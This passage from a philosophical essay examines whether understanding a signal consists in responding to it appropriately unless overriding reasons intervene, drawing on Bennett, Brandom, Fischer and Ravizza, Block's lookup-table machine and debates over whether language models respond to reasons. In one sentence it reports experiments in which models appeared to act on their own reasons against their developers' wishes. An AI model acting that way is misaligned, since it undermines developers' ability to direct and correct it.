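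Putnam expected behaviourists to object that nobody could test his story, and he replied that we could look inside people's heads. If scientists found brain waves that a simple scheme decoded into coherent English, and the decoded text matched what ordinary people were thinking, he thought it would be silly to refuse to apply the scheme to super-super-spartans. The same evidence would settle the prisoner's case for most of us. This suggests that we ordinarily treat the prisoner's silence and his brain as two sources of evidence about the same thing, which fits the evidential reading of the criterion better than the constitutive one.

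### Inventing reasons

The prisoner also shows how the criterion might become empty. If a man who never responds to a signal can understand it, we can apparently say that anyone understands anything, as long as we invent a good enough reason for their failure to respond. Someone might insist that the tourist who swam under the red flag understood it but was desperate to see the fish.

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, an essay on how to infer what animals think from what they do, Bennett (1990) describes the general mistake. Behaviour shows what an animal thinks only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. So we could make up a belief and a desire to explain each thing the animal does. For example, we could say it climbed the tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, or because it wanted food and thought the top of the tree was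 edible. Bennett calls this the "libertine procedure" and says it is worthless because it is too easy. It predicts nothing, since it doesn't connect what the animal wants at one time with what it wants at another.

His remedy has two parts. We should tie beliefs to what the animal's senses could tell it, and we should assume that its desires stay roughly the same unless something observable changes them, as a large meal changes a desire for food. An animal whose basic desires changed quickly and without outward signs would be impossible to predict or explain. (The assumption of steady desires is less safe for language models, whose dispositions can shift with the prompt.)

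With these constraints, we can test the story about the fish. Suppose that seeing the fish is worth 9 to the tourist and a plain dip is worth 2, while the danger, if he knows about it, counts for 6 against going in. If he understands the flag, he will swim under a red flag when there are fish, because 9 is more than 6. When the water is too murky to see any, he will stay out, because 2 is less than 6. Under a green flag he will swim on both days. If he doesn't understand the flag, he will swim in all four cases. So we can't find out whether he understands the flag by watching him on days with fish, however long we watch. We have to weaken the supposed reason until it no longer outweighs the danger, and then see whether the colour of the flag makes a difference.

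Offering him £50 to stay on the sand would not help much, since he might take the money whether or not he understood the flag. A better test would be to tell him he could see the same fish at the next cove, five minutes' walk away, under a green flag. He has a good reason to walk there if he knows about the danger and just wants to see the fish, but not if he thinks the flag is decoration.

A defender could keep inventing overriding reasons, but we can test them against the tourist's other behavior. If he went in on the murky day because he had lost his ring, he should look for it on green-flag days too, and stop when he finds it. If his supposed desires grow strong whenever the red flag flies and disappear whenever someone checks for them, the simpler explanation is that he doesn't understand the flag.

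The test can be inconclusive. A reckless swimmer may understand the flag but give the danger no weight at all, so the flag never affects whether he swims. We would then have to consider his other responses, such as whether he tells a nervous friend to stay out. If he has no interest in anyone's safety and no wish to talk about it, his case is much like the prisoner's. This leaves open how sensitive to reasons an agent must be to count as responding to them. The charge of emptiness is still mistaken about ordinary cases, because in those cases an overriding reason has consequences beyond the one failure it is supposed to excuse.

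### Defining the states together

The stakes test helps us apply the criterion, but the criterion still contains mental words. The most ambitious reply to Chisholm and Geach is to define understanding, belief and desire together. Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, are a modest version of this. Roughly, a person desires something if she is disposed to do things that would bring it about if her beliefs were true. She believes something if she is disposed to do things that would satisfy her desires if that belief and her others were true. Each definition mentions the other state, so we can only check an agent's dispositions against the two together.

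Functionalism, the theory that mental states are whatever internal states play certain causal roles, offers a way to remove the mental words altogether. Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, explains the method, which comes from Lewis and uses a device called a Ramsey sentence. We write down how the states interact with one another, with perception and with behaviour, and then replace their names with variables. Schlosser's example is pain, but we can do the same for the red flag. Let R(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) say that:

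- seeing a red flag while in x₁ tends to cause x₂;
- x₂ and x₃ together tend to keep a person out of the water;
- x₄, together with the sight of someone drowning, tends to send a person in even when she is in x₂ and x₃.

Then S understands the flag if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃∃x₄ [R(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and S is in x₁]. That is, there are four internal states that interact in these ways, and S is in the first. We can recognise x₁ as understanding the flag, x₂ as believing that swimming is dangerous, x₃ as wanting to be safe and x₄ as wanting to save lives. But the definition uses none of those words, and it covers the rescuer's overriding reason without using the word "reason".

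This removes the circle. But the formula above is much too short, because an automatic gate with a colour sensor and an emergency override could probably satisfy it. A serious version would have to include a large part of human psychology, and nobody has written one out. The reply also changes the theory by requiring internal states that cause one another in the right pattern, when the behavioural criterion set no conditions on an agent's internal workings. Two agents with the same dispositions to behave could differ in whether they have such states.

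Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use the method too. Dispositions generally have causal bases (a glass is fragile because of its molecular structure), and the variables could stand for the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. In his view, the real difference between the two theories is that only functionalists allow internal states to represent things. He then rejects behaviourism for other reasons. For example, a person may intend to do a master's degree in law before she has any idea how to go about it, and no particular type of behaviour goes with that intention.

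The same is true of understanding the advice "You should do a master's in law", since the advice doesn't call for any particular movement. But this seems a less serious problem for the behavioural criterion than for the theories Schlosser attacks. Someone might respond appropriately to the advice by asking about courses, saving money or arguing back. The criterion doesn't require these responses to look alike, but it does require some account of what they have in common.

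### Explaining the whole pattern

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson give a different reply, which *AI Wellbeing* calls interpretationism. Dennett holds that any system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, we look for the whole set of beliefs, desires and understood signals that makes the best sense of everything the agent does and would do, rather than defining understanding separately and then adding a clause about reasons. The mutual dependence that troubled Chisholm is then no more vicious than solving two equations together for two unknowns.

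The obvious worry is that this is too generous. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closes a switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees and perceives that it is colder. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with most of Dennett's approach but adds a "unity condition", under which we may attribute beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing relevant in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, detecting the chemical is enough to explain the movement, so the condition does not allow us to say that the creature thinks food is near.

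Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, shows what would satisfy the condition. Suppose that when one animal calls, its companions run, freeze, climb, dig or search, depending on their situation. We could list these responses separately, but if the only simple thing they have in common is that each is appropriate to the information that a predator is nearby, that is evidence that the animals believe there is one.

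Bennett's condition gives the criterion much of what it needs. The cautious swimmer's many different responses to the flag are united by the fact that they suit the information that swimming here is dangerous. "Appropriately" is then part of the best description of the evidence, and not an assumption we made about her in advance. The condition also rules out the device with the urns, which has two inputs and two fixed habits of response. Taken literally, the criterion implied that the device understood the lantern code, and the condition gives us a principled reason to deny this without looking inside the device.

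Bennett accepts Dennett's view that two somewhat different accounts of what an animal thinks and wants may fit the evidence equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. An interpretationist would have to say the same if "he understands but doesn't care" and "he doesn't understand" both fitted everything that a person did and would do. This is a drawback of interpretationism, and it is harder to accept for the prisoner, who knows perfectly well which description is true of him, than for a reckless stranger on a beach.

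### Stereotypes and excuses

Eric Schwitzgebel offered a more relaxed account of belief in 2002. On his view, to have a belief is to fit a stereotype, which is a cluster of dispositions that we associate with having that belief. A person can depart from the stereotype in some respects and still have the belief, particularly if the circumstances excuse the departure. *AI Wellbeing* reports that the cluster includes dispositions to think, to have conscious experiences and to behave in certain ways, and that those who match only part of it are borderline cases.

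The stereotype for the red flag would include staying out, warning others, giving the right answer when asked what the flag means, and being surprised to see lifeguards swimming for fun. The rescuer departs from it once, with an excellent excuse, while the tourist departs from it in almost every respect. A child who always obeys the flag but thinks it means that the lifeguards are tired would fall somewhere in between, which seems right.

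This explains why we can apply the criterion confidently without being able to list every possible overriding reason. But it doesn't tell us which excuses to accept, so we still need Bennett's constraints and the stakes test. It also gives up the precision of "if and only if". And it keeps the mental terms, so it accepts Chisholm's conclusion more than it answers it. Including conscious experience is optional. *AI Wellbeing* finds no argument in Schwitzgebel that including it explains more than an account limited to behaviour and thought.

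### Missing the train

Words such as "if" provide a harder test. An operator can't understand "If it rained in Rome in 1820, stop the crane" without understanding "if", and a common view is that understanding "if" consists partly in being disposed to infer Q from P and "if P, then Q" (modus ponens). Besson (2010), in *Understanding the Logical Constants and Dispositions*, argues that this view is wrong. In one example, you plan to buy an ice cream and believe that you will. Then you look at your watch and realise that if you buy one, you will miss your train. You give up the ice cream instead of concluding that you will miss your train.

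You clearly understood "if", since that is why you changed your plan, yet you believed both premises and didn't draw the conclusion. Besson holds that a disposition must show itself whenever its conditions are met, so a dispositional account implies that you lost the disposition, and your understanding with it, which is absurd. People often believe two such premises and infer nothing because something distracts them, so it doesn't help to insist that you drew the conclusion for an instant and then dropped it.

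Paul Boghossian's version allows for changes of mind, because the disposition is either to believe Q or to reject one of the premises. Besson replies that the premises alone don't explain why you would reject one. We would have to divide the disposition into several, including one to infer Q from the premises and another to reject P when you believe "if P, then Q" and reject Q. The ice cream case is still an exception to the first. The second looks like it requires understanding "not", which seems too much to demand of someone who merely understands "if".

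Much of this depends on Besson's claim that dispositions can't fail to show in the right conditions. Masks are apparent counterexamples, though she argues elsewhere that they don't rescue the account. But the behavioural criterion has its own way of handling the case, close to Gilbert Harman's suggestion that other considerations may override the disposition. You want to catch the train and still can, so you have a good reason not to settle on the conclusion that you will miss it. The criterion should also excuse people who are distracted, since distraction is a kind of interference. That leaves people who believe both premises but can't be bothered to draw the conclusion. Nothing prevents them from drawing it and they have no reason against it, but they have no reason to draw it either. The criterion should excuse them too, just as it should excuse a swimmer who sees the red flag go up while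 she is packing to go home.

Besson instead proposes that understanding "if" requires knowing the proposition that P and "if P, then Q" together entail Q. You can know this and still be free to give up the ice cream, but unlimited freedom would go too far. It is hard to believe that someone understands "if" when they sincerely agree that the premises entail the conclusion but never draw such a conclusion, give up a premise or change a plan, even when a great deal depends on it and nothing stands in the way. Lewis Carroll told a similar story in 1895, and many philosophers have concluded from it that knowing a rule of logic must at some point involve being disposed to use it. Besson disagrees. Her account also has to explain how young children seem to understand "if" and reason well with it long before they can state any rule.

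## Responding to a reason and merely conforming to it

A thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below 20 degrees. A trained parrot says "red" when its trainer holds up something red. A honeybee follows another bee's dance in the hive and then flies toward the food. All three respond reliably, and their responses suit the situation. But it would be odd to say that cold air gives the thermostat a reason to do anything. The owner has a reason to want the heating on, and the thermostat merely conforms to that reason.

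The distinction matters because the "unless" clause of the behavioural criterion refers to reasons. A thermostat never has an overriding reason, so it satisfies the clause automatically, as does the device with the urns. If understanding a signal involves treating it as a reason that other reasons can outweigh, we need to know what treating it that way requires.

### Grades of reasons-responsiveness

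The best-known way of grading responses to reasons comes from work on moral responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people must have over their actions to deserve praise or blame for them. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a critical paper, sets out their definitions, which apply to the "mechanism" behind an action. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer uses this word to mean roughly the way the action comes about. Examples include ordinary practical reasoning and a neurosurgeon's secret stimulation of the brain.

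Suppose a swimmer stays out of the water. The mechanism that leads her to do so is strongly reasons-responsive if, in every possible situation where it operates and there is sufficient reason to do something else, she would recognise that reason, choose to act on it and do so. It is weakly reasons-responsive if she would do all this in at least one such situation. Fischer and Ravizza call recognising the reason receptivity, and choosing to act on it and doing so reactivity.

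A person can be responsible without being strongly responsive to reasons. A weak-willed shoplifter knows that he shouldn't steal and could resist, but steals anyway, and we still blame him. Weak responsiveness, however, isn't enough for responsibility. Suppose a shoplifter would hold back only if a teenager in the café next door were reading a certain novel. He is weakly responsive, but this one odd exception hardly makes him responsible. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

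Fischer and Ravizza's solution, moderate responsiveness, combines weak reactivity with a more demanding kind of receptivity. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider could make sense of, given the agent's own values and beliefs, and the pattern must have some basis in reality. For example, someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should see that a stronger reason is sufficient too. To test for such a pattern, we imagine interviewing the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. One instance is enough for reactivity, because they think a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any.

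The table applies these grades to a thermostat, a dog that has learned to stay out of the sea when a red flag is flying, and a person who knows the flag code. The dog's responses are guesses about how an ordinary, fairly devoted dog would behave.

| Situation | Thermostat | Dog | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual signal (cold air, or a red flag) | Heats | Stays out | Stays out |
| No signal | Stops heating | Goes in | Goes in if she feels like a swim |
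| A strong reason against the usual response (a gas leak, or someone drowning) | Heats | Goes in for its owner, perhaps not for a stranger | Goes in, or sees that she should and doesn't dare |
| A false signal (an ice cube on the sensor, or a red towel on a pole) | Heats | Stays out | Goes in once she sees that it's a towel |
| A new rule (18 degrees will do, or the danger flag is now purple) | Heats at 19 until someone turns the dial | Needs retraining | Changes at once |
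| Grade | None, or weak on a loose reading | Weak, with patchy receptivity | Moderate |

How reasons-responsive the thermostat is depends on what "recognise" means. Warm air is a sufficient reason to stop heating, and the thermostat stops when the air is warm. If recognising a reason is just changing what one does when the reasons change, the thermostat is weakly reasons-responsive. Recognising may take more than that, but Fischer and Ravizza don't specify what in their definitions. They had little need to, because they were writing about people, and Fischer presupposes that the agent can recognise reasons.

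The imaginary interview doesn't fill the gap either. A dog can't take part in it, and it may make those who can seem more capable than they are, because the interviewer supplies the reasons. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* discusses an experiment in which autistic participants said what would have happened if a stated event had not occurred. Of those who answered correctly, only 44% also passed a standard test of predicting what a person with a false belief will do, against 76% of the comparison group. The paper's explanation is that they reasoned well about an imaginary situation when the experimenter described it, but had more trouble coming up with one unprompted. Similarly, a swimmer might agree in an interview that a red towel is no reason to stay out of the water, yet never wonder on the beach whether the thing on the pole is a flag or a towel.

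### Bennett's bees

In 1963 Jonathan Bennett couldn't explain why an amoeba's movement away from a drop of acid didn't count as a report of where the acid was, or at least as a sign that the amoeba had a belief about it. Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, recalls spending the summer writing an answer, which became the book *Rationality* (1964). By "rationality" he meant whatever makes human minds different in kind from those of other animals. His method was to start with behaviour that plainly isn't rational, the dancing of honeybees, and add to it piece by piece until it is rational.

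Dennett's *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality* retraces Bennett's argument about the dances of bees. Other bees learn from the dances where food is, but Bennett denied that the dances are symbols. He argued that a symbol is linked to what it stands for by convention, that conventions require reasons, and that bees have no reasons. Their dancing conforms to rules, but the bees do not have those rules. To have a rule, a creature must be able to break it, and other creatures must be able to show that they have noticed. Bennett therefore imagined bees that perform a special "denial" if and only if they have just seen a dance or a flight that they know to be against the rules.

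Bennett then gave the bees dances about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food, built from parts that they could recombine. The denials also had to be open to challenge, because otherwise one irresponsible bee could destroy the hive's whole stock of reasons by denying everything. So the bees needed a way to object that another bee had given a bad reason for a claim, which requires some idea that a good form of argument is good every time. By this stage the bees can respond to what is past or general as well as to what is in front of them, and he took this to be the difference he was looking for. A dog that stays out when it sees the flag responds to something present, whereas a lifeguard who takes the flag down because yesterday's jellyfish have gone, and because red flags should fly only when there is danger, responds to a fact about the past and a general rule.

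Dennett mainly objects that Bennett left out the cases in between. Many organisms do things for reasons without having reasons. Some gazelles leap high into the air when a predator chases them, which advertises their strength and persuades it to chase a weaker one. The leaping evolved for that reason, but neither the gazelle nor the predator needs to know it. Dennett adds that young children perform thousands of speech acts before they clearly have reasons for what they say, and on Bennett's strict view they would not be communicating.

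The point about children is a good reason to doubt Bennett's requirements for communication, but the gazelles seem to me to support him. If an animal can do what there is good reason to do without having the reason, then merely conforming to reasons is common in nature, and something must distinguish it from the human case. Bennett's claim was also narrower than it may sound. *On Being Simple Minded* points out that he expressed no clear opinion on whether bees have beliefs and desires.

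In 1976 Bennett retracted his arguments that beliefs about the past and general beliefs require each other, and that both require language. Ten years later he thought the retraction had been too hasty. In *Thoughtful Brutes*, Bennett (1988) calls his attempt "incomplete, and partly wrong", and assumes that the only mark of intentional behaviour is that it adapts finely and quickly to relevant changes. He discusses experiments in which a young cockerel that saw an apparent predator was most likely to give an alarm call if there was a hen in the next cage, less likely if there was another male, and almost certain not to if the cage was empty. This rules out a simple reflex to predators. But the bird could see the next cage, so it might have had a fixed response to seeing a predator and a neighbour together. Bennett wanted to know what the bird would do with only indirect evidence of a neighbour,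 and whether experience would change what it treated as evidence.

In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, Bennett (1978) thought the mark of a mind was flexibility and the ability to learn, so a large stock of correct responses would not be enough. He imagines a very complex device that is wired to carry on a dialogue but can't learn anything. It would pass a conversational test for a mind without having one.

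This is a better test than the size of a repertoire, but Bennett took it too far. He doubted that chimpanzees who had learned an artificial language could use it very intentionally, because he thought their use of it was too regular. The cautious swimmer's response to the red flag is also extremely regular, which shows only that nothing unusual has happened yet.

### Brandom's parrot

The American philosopher Robert Brandom compared a parrot with a person when both reliably say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot may detect red just as well, but only the person treats "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" and implying "That's coloured". Unlike the parrot, she commits herself to what follows from her claim, and other people can ask her to justify it. For Brandom, understanding a claim means being able to tell what it commits one to and what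 would justify it.

*On General Language Understanding* (Schlangen 2023) applies this idea to computers. People who test language systems treat a correct answer as a symptom of some inner state, but in everyday life people treat an answer more like a promise. When a computer's answer is no, they want to know why, and who will take responsibility if the reasons turn out to be bad. Schlangen doubts that such commitments could ever be wholly independent of human beings. That may be right about responsibility, but an agent can understand something without being responsible for it. A seven-year-old who passes on a message from the doctor may understand it, though nobody would hold her responsible for its being true.

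A more serious problem is that drawing an inference is also a response. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red", and to squawk when another bird calls the same thing green. Suppose the training continues until the bird makes every move a competent speaker would, even in unrehearsed conversations. If this bird understands "red", then the first parrot lacked only further dispositions, which the behavioural criterion can include. If it still doesn't understand, then inferences were not what the first parrot lacked. Brandom would probably accept that it understands, since he treats grasping a concept as a kind of practical mastery. His proposal then looks more like a demanding version of the criterion than a rival to it.

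### Getting a word right

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that using language involves a different kind of success from that of a parrot that says "red" and gets a nut. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper from the University of St. Gallen, quotes the distinction from a book he published in 2016. For Taylor, a response is not yet linguistic if we can define the right response as whatever brings success in some non-linguistic task. The paper gives the example of an ape that presses the one button marked "banana", out of some 500, because it wants a banana. The ape succeeds if it gets the banana, and we can describe that success without mentioning language. If the ape instead tried to describe the banana vividly, it would succeed only if its words had what Taylor calls intrinsic rightness, meaning that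 they were right for the thing described.

We can test for the difference by changing the reward while the right word stays the same. Suppose the trainer starts giving the parrot nuts for saying "red" when it sees blue things. The parrot will switch, and from its point of view nothing has gone wrong. A person might also call blue things red for money, but she would know that she was saying something false, and she would still tell a friend to look for the blue door if that was the right one.

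Taylor's distinction is hard to apply because we must already know what the performer is trying to do, and that is much of what was in question. According to the St. Gallen paper, machine translation is a genuinely linguistic task because nobody can say what makes a translation correct without referring to language. But this describes the task the engineers set, and the performer's own task may be different. The parrot's trainer also set a linguistic task, naming colours correctly, while the parrot was working for nuts.

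Taylor's distinction also doesn't cover all signals. The cautious swimmer wants to avoid drowning, and we can describe her success without mentioning language. But she surely understands the flag, so understanding signals in general can't require an interest in intrinsic rightness.

### Taking the flag as a reason

Suppose the colour red makes a swimmer uneasy, so he stays on the sand whenever the red flag is up, though he has never consciously noticed it. The flag is a reason why he stays out, because it explains his behaviour, but it isn't *his* reason. Schlosser argues in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* that an agent's reasons are the considerations the agent takes as reasons.

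Schlosser reaches this view after considering two others. On the desire-belief model, people act for a reason when a desire and a belief that make the action sensible cause it in the right way. The cautious swimmer, for example, wants to be safe and believes that the water is dangerous. Schlosser objects that a person can act on a desire without seeing anything good or worthwhile in what she is doing. On the deliberative model, reasons are the things a person consciously weighs beforehand. This requirement is too strict, because someone who jumps into a river to save a drowning child acts for a reason even if she had no time to weigh anything. But she does take the child's danger as a reason, and Schlosser keeps this part of the deliberative model.

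His view exposes an ambiguity in the behavioural criterion. A weak-willed swimmer understands the flag and thinks he ought to stay out, but goes in every time because the water looks so inviting. Whether he has an overriding reason depends on how reasons are weighed. The pleasure motivates him more strongly than the danger does, but he doesn't judge it the weightier reason, and Schlosser thinks it unpromising to reduce weight in judgement to motivational strength. The criterion should count a reason as overriding if it outweighs the others in either way, because otherwise it implies that the swimmer doesn't understand a flag he feels guilty about ignoring. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he is receptive to the reason but fails to react to it, and understanding seems to require mainly receptivity.

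Taking something as a reason can't be sufficient for understanding it. The visitor with a superstition about red cloth takes the flag as a reason to keep out of the sea, but only because of the superstition. To exclude this case, we would have to add that the agent takes the flag as a reason because of what it signals.

It is also unclear what taking something as a reason involves. Schlosser asks whether it is an attitude towards a proposition or a matter of having and showing certain dispositions. If it is a belief that the flag is a reason to stay out, then only someone with the concept of a reason can act for one. That presumably excludes toddlers, though a toddler can surely keep away from the stove because it is hot. It seems more plausible that taking the flag as a reason is a set of dispositions, such as giving it some weight, citing it when someone asks, and ignoring it once it turns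 out to be a towel. But a defender of the behavioural criterion can then keep the criterion by adding these dispositions to it.

### Animals without language

Dogs are a problem for anyone who ties reasons closely to language. Glock (2019), in *Agency, intelligence and reasons in animals*, uses the name "lingualism" for the old view that creatures without language are capable only of "mere behaviour". He argues from the bottom up that higher animals can act intelligently, intentionally and for reasons. His argument depends heavily on treating intelligence as the ability to deal flexibly with situations and tasks that may be new to the animal. A dog shows this flexibility without language when it finds its usual path to the beach fenced off, tries the next gap and then digs.

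A critic might answer that a real reason is one the agent can use anywhere. Someone who learns that the tide is coming in can use that fact to move her towel, plan her lunch or win an argument. Dogs can't do much of this. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, replies that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for action are tied to a particular context. For a reason to be the animal's own, it must be connected with other reasons and the animal must be capable of getting things wrong, but the reason need not be available for every kind of inference.

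This seems right for simple signals. If the dog heeds the whistle when nothing else is going on, ignores it when its owner is in trouble, and stops heeding it once it no longer means anything, we have good grounds for saying that the dog treats the whistle as a reason. The dog may still fall short of Fischer and Ravizza's moderate grade of reasons-responsiveness, because Fischer counts moral reasons among those the agent must recognise, but that is a standard for responsibility. Delon (2024) suggests in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that dogs playing in a park may be agents of some sort, and even follow tacit rules, without being moral agents. Bennett's point about the past and the general probably does limit which signals a dog can understand, but the fact that no dog will understand "It rained in Rome in 1820" doesn't show that no dog understands "Stay".

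### Are language models guided by reasons?

Unlike dogs, language models have plenty of language, and it is doubtful whether they want anything. The St. Gallen paper combines Glock's idea of intelligence with Taylor's intrinsic rightness and Wittgenstein's remarks on how we judge whether a pupil can read. We judge that she can, without examining her brain, when she gets through many different texts she could not have memorized. On the paper's account, a system understands a language if it performs genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people do and can adapt to new inputs and new tasks without explicit instruction.

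The paper's evidence dates from December 2022 and mostly concerns BERT, an early language model. At that time, BERT-based models scored 91.3 on a well-known set of language tests, against 87.1 for people. After four days of general training on sixteen chips, the original BERT had needed only half an hour of extra training on one chip to learn a question-answering task. The paper still concluded that such models came close to understanding language but did not quite understand it. BERT gave almost the same completions for "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...", and it could not switch between tasks as people do in conversation. These shortcomings are weak evidence about today's leading models, which rarely misread a simple "not" and can translate, joke and debate in one conversation. By the paper's own standards, there is a good case that they understand language.

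But those standards leave out a kind of autonomy that matters for the behavioural criterion. A person can ask whether a text is worth translating, or whether translating it would be wrong. The paper treated this autonomy as science fiction for machines and did not require it for understanding, but an agent with overriding reasons would need something like it. Language models now turn down some requests, and two papers from 2026 lead to opposite conclusions about whether they do so for reasons.

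Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide what language models produce. At each step, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. This can make the output vary, but Keshet argues that a random pick is not a choice. Having the model write out its reasoning and compare several answers does not change this, in Keshet's view, because the model then selects an answer by its likelihood, its consistency or an outside score, not by recognising the reasons for it as reasons.

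This rests on a distinction between two kinds of aboutness, which Keshet calls intrinsic and derived. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is intrinsically about the dog, and it means something to the person who has it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C has derived aboutness because it is about the temperature only insofar as people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet holds that language models have only derived aboutness.

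In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models arguably show some reasons-responsiveness already. Developers train them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for anyone whose friend has written a mediocre novel and wants an opinion. No fixed rule covers such cases, so the model has to weigh the considerations each time. Sekatskaya also cites experiments in which models appeared to act on reasons of their own, against their developers' wishes. To the complaint that models only predict text, the answer is that this confuses what training rewards with the mechanism that training produces. (Natural selection rewards only reproduction, and it produced eyes.)

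Sekatskaya and Keshet both appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, and neither thinks that acting freely requires randomness. They disagree about functionalism. Sekatskaya holds that if a model's internal states play the causal role that recognising a reason plays in people, then the model recognises reasons, but Keshet holds that those states could play that role and still mean nothing to the model.

Keshet replies to functionalism that equivalent inputs and outputs don't show that a system's states are meaningful for it. But Sekatskaya's functionalism, which follows Lewis, is about the causes and effects of internal states, so two systems with the same outputs could differ in whether they recognise reasons. Keshet needs the stronger claim that even the right internal organisation would not make a system's states meaningful for it, and supports this largely with older arguments such as John Searle's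 Chinese room. The fact that statistics govern the model's behaviour doesn't show that it fails to recognise reasons, because chemistry governs a swimmer's behaviour and a swimmer can still recognise them. Dennett credits Bennett with seeing in 1964 that a complex physical explanation of some behaviour doesn't rule out a mental one.

Sekatskaya's argument also has a gap. A system must have reasons of its own before it can respond to them, and Sekatskaya's question, why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons could not respond to its own, assumes that it has some. A model that balances honesty against kindness may be tracking the user's reasons, just as a satnav that avoids toll roads tracks the driver's reasons without having any of its own. The claim is also modest, since weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason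 and acts on it, and a thermostat meets that requirement if "recognise" is read loosely.

Evidence about a model's internal workings could therefore change Sekatskaya's view more easily than Keshet's. A functionalist would have to give up the claim if researchers found nothing inside a model that worked like the weighing of reasons. Keshet could accept that a model had such states and still deny that they meant anything to it. Keshet's main hint is that contact with the world through the senses, movement or experience would make the difference.

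## Right responses from the wrong mechanism

The thermostat, the parrot that says "That's red" and the device with the urns would all fail some further test, so a defender of the behavioural criterion can say that each lacks some of the dispositions that understanding requires. The defender can't say this about a machine that Ned Block (1981) described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It would respond sensibly to anything anyone said to it, but it would look up every response in a list.

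Block, an American philosopher, attacked the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever, so his argument applies to understanding with little change. He spoke of a capacity because an intelligent being who plays dumb, like the prisoner of war, could still respond sensibly. The "unless" clause in the behavioural criterion allows for the same kind of case.

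He also saw that cases like the prisoner's show only that someone can be intelligent without behaving intelligently. The opposite case is much harder to imagine, because anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly would presumably have to be intelligent.

### A list of every sensible conversation

In Block's thought experiment, a judge types messages to a machine for an hour. Only so many sentences fit into an hour of typing, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A well-funded team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which the machine's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers base them on what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

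When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up. If the judge asks what a red flag on a beach means, the machine might reply that it means Bertha is staying on her towel. A programmer thought of that reply and stored it, and the machine retrieved it without working out anything about flags.

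To estimate the size of the list, Block started from a figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumed arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He also described a more economical version that stores a branching tree, with one reply to each possible sequence of remarks by the judge. Only the judge's remarks then multiply the possibilities. On the same assumptions, the two versions grow like this:

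| Exchanges (one sentence each) | Strings of meaningful sentences | Replies in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 6 | 10¹⁸⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The strings column is too high, since many strings of meaningful sentences are not sensible conversations, but the exact figures hardly matter because even the tree for two exchanges needs about 10³⁰ replies. If eight billion people each wrote one reply a second, they would need about four trillion years, nearly 300 times the age of the universe. The tree for six exchanges has more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which physicists usually put at around 10⁸⁰.

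The argument itself is short:

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything the judge types.
2. The machine has no intelligence of its own.
3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

The first premise is true by construction. For the second, Block relies on our judgement, once we know how the machine works, that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligent, not that everyone must think as humans do. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he says, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology worked on different principles.

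The behavioural criterion covers action as well as talk, and this machine can only type. But Block thought the same method would work for a robot. He imagined beings whose eyes send the brain only grids of black and white dots. The number of possible grids of a given size is finite, and so is the number of sequences of them in an hour. Programmers could in principle list every sequence of inputs and store a suitable movement for each.

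Suppose we put such a robot in the crane. It stops when the foreman shouts "Stop the crane!", unless its load is hanging over a crowded pavement. If he announces at nine o'clock that a whistle now means stop, the robot stops for whistles at ten, because its list has separate entries for mornings when he has made that announcement. Bennett's unity condition, which ruled out the device with the urns, doesn't rule out this robot, because its many responses all suit the information that the foreman wants the crane to stop. The behavioural criterion therefore implies that the robot understands the order. If it doesn't, the constitutive reading is false.

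### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Many people first reply that the machine is impossible. *Understanding AI* (2024) reports an argument by McDermott that the tree grows so fast that a humanlike version is at best logically possible. Block had anticipated this objection. He answered that if the claim is about what intelligence is, a counterexample only has to be conceivable. He also thought the machine might be more feasible than it looks. Basic English has only 850 words, and matter might turn out to be infinitely divisible, which would remove the limit on how much a small machine could store.

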